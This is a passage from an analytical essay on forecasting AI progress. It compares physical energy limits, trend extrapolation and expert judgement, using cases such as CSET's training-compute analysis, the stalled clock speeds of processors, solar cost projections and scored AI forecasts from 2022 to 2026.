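Heat limits single chips too. A reader of *The Kelvin Limit* cited a 2003 calculation for switches packed as densely as possible. Even if each used the minimum energy, they would give off 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre, around a thousand times as much as the same area of the sun's surface. Designers would have to space the switches further apart or run them more slowly.

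### How much AI could run below these limits

Sharma estimates how much AI a given energy supply could run by multiplying the power available, the share of it that goes to AI, and the operations per joule. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If all of it went to AI at 10¹² FLOP per joule, it would support 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per second. That is about as much computation as two billion human brains do at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each, with an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten either way.

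One percent of the world's energy would run the equivalent of 20 million brains on today's hardware. With the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues think possible, the same energy would run 4 billion, about half the number of people alive. A workforce of that size would need no new physics and little additional energy. Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't currently limit machine cognition.

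A forecaster who predicts a slow takeoff from these limits would have to show that going far beyond human level takes more computing power than the limits allow. Burtsev assumed, for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. Better conventional chips could probably supply that without any extra energy. The limits would matter sooner if the multiple were much larger, but physics does not determine how large it is.

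Nor does it determine how much computation AGI needs in the first place, which is where Cotra disagreed most with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

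## Which method has forecast better

Physics can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, so each method's track record is useful. For forecasts a few years ahead, simple extrapolation has usually done at least as well as expert judgement, including on AI. It has failed badly when a trend grew much faster than something it depended on. Forecasters who reason from limits have done well in those cases, but poorly when engineers could change the design that the limit applied to.

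### A doubling every 3.4 months

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 11.5-fold growth a year, compared with 1.4-fold under Moore's law.

*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Ryan Carey's argument that the computing power used in training runs could not keep growing so fast for long. Carey, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that computing power per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so most of the growth came from higher spending. He estimated that even Google and Amazon could sustain that growth in spending for only about two and a half more years.

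In *AI and Compute*, a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what it would cost to keep up with the trend in training compute. At Google's prices for rented chips, a training run on the trend would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021. It would have cost $13.25 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than US GDP by June 2026.

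Their dates hardly depended on their assumptions. Even if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the last date moved only to May 2027. They also calculated that by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed this by one year.

Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and perhaps already had. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of what the trend implied. Extended to the end of 2025, the trend gives about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times the compute used in the largest training runs that year.

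They were less successful at predicting what came next. They expected researchers to turn partly away from "the dominant strategy of the past decade—more compute" towards better algorithms and specialised applications. Developers improved their algorithms but also kept increasing compute. Between GPT-3's release and 2025, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year, or more than a thousandfold in total. A commenter on the 2019 post had suggested how such growth could happen, with manufacturers building more factories if a new use for chips paid well enough.

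Lohn and Musser also argued that computation had stopped getting cheaper in 2017, and that savings from using less precise numbers were close to their practical limits. Dettmers made much the same argument nearly four years later, after Nvidia had halved numerical precision twice more.

### Why processors never reached 10 gigahertz

In 1996 Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive, forecast that processors in 2011 would have a billion transistors and run at 10 gigahertz. Both figures extended long-standing trends. Intel's mainstream desktop processors of 2011 did have about a billion transistors, but they ran at less than 4 gigahertz, and even the fastest desktop chips of 2024 reached only about 6 gigahertz.

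The difference comes from heat. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. For decades, each new generation of chips shrank a transistor's width to about 0.7 of its former size. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, and clock speed rose by 1/0.7. Power per transistor therefore fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7), or about half. Each transistor also took up half the area, so the heat per square centimetre stayed the same.

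In the early 2000s, engineers found that they could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors would leak too much current when switched off. With voltage fixed, power per transistor stays constant while its area halves, so each generation of chips gives off twice as much heat per square centimetre as the last. In a 2001 lecture, Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that if the trends continued, chips would reach the power density of a nuclear reactor by 2005 and of the sun's surface by 2015. Chipmakers stopped competing on clock speed a few years later.

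Chip engineers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip instead of raising the clock speed. A forecast of clock speed therefore failed, while a forecast of total computing power per chip would have done much better. Engineers could not keep raising clock speed without lowering the voltage, but they had other ways to get more computation. Likewise, a forecast of one input to AI, such as the size of the largest training run, is more likely to fail than a forecast of what models can do.

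### Electricity for the internet and for AI

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy could be using half of the grid's power within a decade. The coal industry promoted the claim. According to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025), the industry said information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, and power companies built hundreds of unnecessary plants.

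Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. Adding home computers and networks would still leave the total far below what Huber and Mills forecast. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that Huber and Mills's starting estimate of the internet's electricity use was about eight times too high. The forecast also underestimated how much more efficient computers would become.

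Amory Lovins, a physicist who has long argued that forecasters underrate energy efficiency, warned in May 2025 that they were doing so again. Data centres' share of American electricity had risen only from 4.4% to 4.5% in 2024. He estimated that AI's energy efficiency was improving roughly fourfold a year. He doubted that anyone could safely build a power plant that needs 20 to 30 years to pay for itself when demand was so uncertain. He expected data centres to account for only 5–10% of the growth in the world's electricity use up to 2030.

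One year of later data supports that last figure. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and their use grew 17% in 2025 while total use grew 3%, so they accounted for about 8.5% of the increase (1.5% × 17 / 3). If both growth rates continued, their share of the increase would pass 10% in 2027.

Lovins's broader suggestion that demand might disappoint looks worse so far. If each unit of AI work took a quarter of the energy it had taken a year earlier, as he estimated, the 50% rise in AI-focused data centres' electricity use in 2025 means that the amount of work rose about sixfold. Demand therefore grew faster than efficiency, and there were shortages in 2026 rather than a glut. However, Lovins was mainly worried about plants that have to earn money for decades, and two years of strong demand are little evidence of what demand will be in 2045.

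### Limits that engineers got around

In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated how small a transistor could get before the insulation inside it broke down. Their forecast, optimistic at the time, was that transistors could shrink about tenfold, to roughly a quarter of a micrometre, which would allow 10 million to 100 million of them per square centimetre. The industry reached that size in the late 1990s and continued to shrink transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 8 square centimetres, which is 100 to 1,000 times the predicted maximum density.

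Hoeneisen and Mead had calculated correctly for the transistor they knew, but engineers then changed it. They ran it at lower voltages, replaced silicon dioxide with a better insulator in 2007, and from 2011 built the channel that carries the current as an upright fin instead of a flat strip.

In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* that the industry faced several obstacles to smaller transistors with no known solutions. He was right that none were known, but the industry found them within about a decade. Moore's law has since slowed, so anyone who kept predicting its end was eventually partly right. But a company that had planned around the early predictions would have missed several decades of growth.

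Official forecasts of solar power missed by even more. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, although capacity had recently been growing several times faster.

This case is less clearly a failure of reasoning from limits. The agency's main scenarios assumed that governments would keep to policies they had already announced. The agency says these scenarios are not predictions, but many people used them that way. The scenarios were too low because higher sales made panels cheaper and cheaper panels increased sales, a feedback loop that a list of current policies leaves out.

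### Rockets and satellites

Engineering analysis has sometimes shown what was possible long before any trend existed to extend. Epoch AI gives two examples. Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation rests on a formula for the speed a rocket gains, if gravity and air resistance are ignored:

Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the rocket's mass with fuel, and m₁ its mass without. A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen produce exhaust at around 4.5 kilometres a second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh 12 times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but possible. Gunpowder's exhaust moves at about 1 kilometre a second, so the ratio would have to be about 73,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid hydrogen and oxygen without building anything.

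In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed putting three satellites above the equator at the height where an orbit takes one day. Each would stay over the same spot, and together they could relay radio and television to nearly the whole world. The first satellite in such an orbit went up 19 years later.

Arthur C. Clarke chose the right orbit for communications satellites but misjudged when they would arrive. In a letter published in 1945, he guessed that they might be half a century away. He also expected them to need crews, partly because the vacuum tubes in the radio equipment would keep burning out. The transistor, invented two years later, removed that problem. Nobody has counted the designs that looked sound but came to nothing, so these two successes, picked after the fact, don't show how often engineering analysis works.

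### Statistical tests of technology trends

Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so economists have tested extrapolation on many technologies at once. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), used cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and chemicals. For each past year, they forecast later costs from the data available then and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

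They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. It falls by the same amount each year on average, with random shocks that never cancel out. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of years of data. The first term comes from shocks that build up after the forecast. The second comes from having estimated the growth rate from limited data, and it takes over at long horizons. If σ is 0.2, so that costs in a typical year end up about 20% off the trend, the errors are:

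| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 3.5 |

Farmer and Lafond found that actual forecast errors grew with the horizon roughly as a model of this kind predicts. But they kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, which favours extrapolation. The model also assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes, so it allows for random variation but not for a ceiling like the one on clock speeds that Grove did not foresee.

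Rupert Way, Farmer and colleagues compared extrapolation with other methods in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022). They collected 2,905 projections of solar power costs made with the large models that governments use for climate policy. On average, the projections had costs falling 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had them falling more than 6% a year. Costs actually fell 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection.

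Many of those models limited how fast solar could grow or how cheap it could become. No law of physics required these limits, which were mostly judgements about what seemed reasonable. A forecaster who ignored them and extended the trend would have done far better.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who were either specialists or superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

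Participants greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Forecasters therefore underestimated progress in a field that was already improving fast and overestimated it in fields that had barely begun to improve.

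The Forecasting Research Institute notes that simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. It also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risks of the coming century, so a good record over three years is not much evidence about who is right about 2100.

More recent forecasts were similarly cautious. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* scored the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025.

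| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most panellists, 2025: METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
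| AI 2027: yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| AI 2027: score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

The last row shows that extrapolators can also overestimate the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project judged that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, and Todd reports later estimates of 70–90%. The scenario was still one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. Forecasts made one year ahead were closer, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In one of the larger misses, forecasters guessed about 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test, partly because they hadn't extended the trend.

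Todd traces his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster rate would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as tiny, when it was a doubling and implied that 10% would soon become 20%.

The first of these is hard to avoid. The trend began in 2024, so he had only one year of data. With that little data (m = 1), the error in Farmer and Lafond's formula grows almost in proportion to the horizon. Going halfway was a sensible hedge, but it turned out badly.

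*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that extrapolators had also predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled people on its own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the test used an old set of human forecasts and that the people had not worked in teams, though teamwork usually makes forecasters more accurate. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is harder to dismiss because he is a forecaster who had argued a year earlier that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. He changed his mind after AI began solving open problems in mathematics. By late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting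 contest, including first place.

### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about how technology develops over the long run, and much less about AI itself. They call the two sides "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and they say the two differ on whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and what shape progress takes.

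The historian Henry Adams made an extrapolation in the early 1900s that failed badly. He measured how fast coal output was doubling and took this as a law of technological progress in general, and eventually of human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He had applied the trend in one measured quantity to all progress and thought, and extended it for more than a century.

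The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses a more careful version of trend extrapolation. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over and climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He expects this to lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. Computing fits the pattern fairly well, since chips with several processors took over when clock speeds stalled, but passenger aircraft don't, because nothing replaced the jet when speeds levelled off. People may agree on every fact about today's chips and still disagree about which of these two paths AI will follow.

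Fisher and Severini are therefore largely right about forecasts that run to mid-century, which depend on choosing the right historical comparison. They are less convincing about shorter forecasts, because they set aside questions about resources and scaling as technical, and those questions account for much of the disagreement about the next ten years. Researchers were later able to measure the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had got wrong, and AI companies' revenue will settle much of the disagreement between Epoch AI and Nesov.

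Forecasters also revise their predictions faster than people usually revise their broad views of history. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in a large survey of AI experts moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between one year's survey and the next. A shift that large suggests that the experts respond to what AI can do, though it doesn't show that they are now right.

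### Choosing a method for a given question

Reasoning from limits worked best for CSET because training compute was growing so much faster than its inputs. The compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, so a twofold error in Lohn and Musser's chip count would have moved their date by only 3.4 months. The largest run's share of the world's AI computing power now doubles only about once a year, so the same error would move the date by about a year. The argument that training growth must slow around 2030 is sound, but nobody can date the slowdown as precisely as CSET could.

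Limits on training runs also don't directly limit AI ability, because developers can raise it in several other ways. Forecasters have repeatedly been wrong to assume that these would not be enough. For the next two or three years, the trend in measured ability is a better guide than a list of obstacles, unless an obstacle would block all of these methods at once, as a severe shortage of chips might.

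The statistical case for extrapolating to the late 2030s is weak because most AI trends have less than ten years of data, and the fastest ones have about two. By then the outcome will also depend on how much investors spend and what governments allow. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that extrapolators have a much worse record in predicting such decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly put the largest training run of 2024 at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and predicted chatbots that would develop into agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture were wrong.
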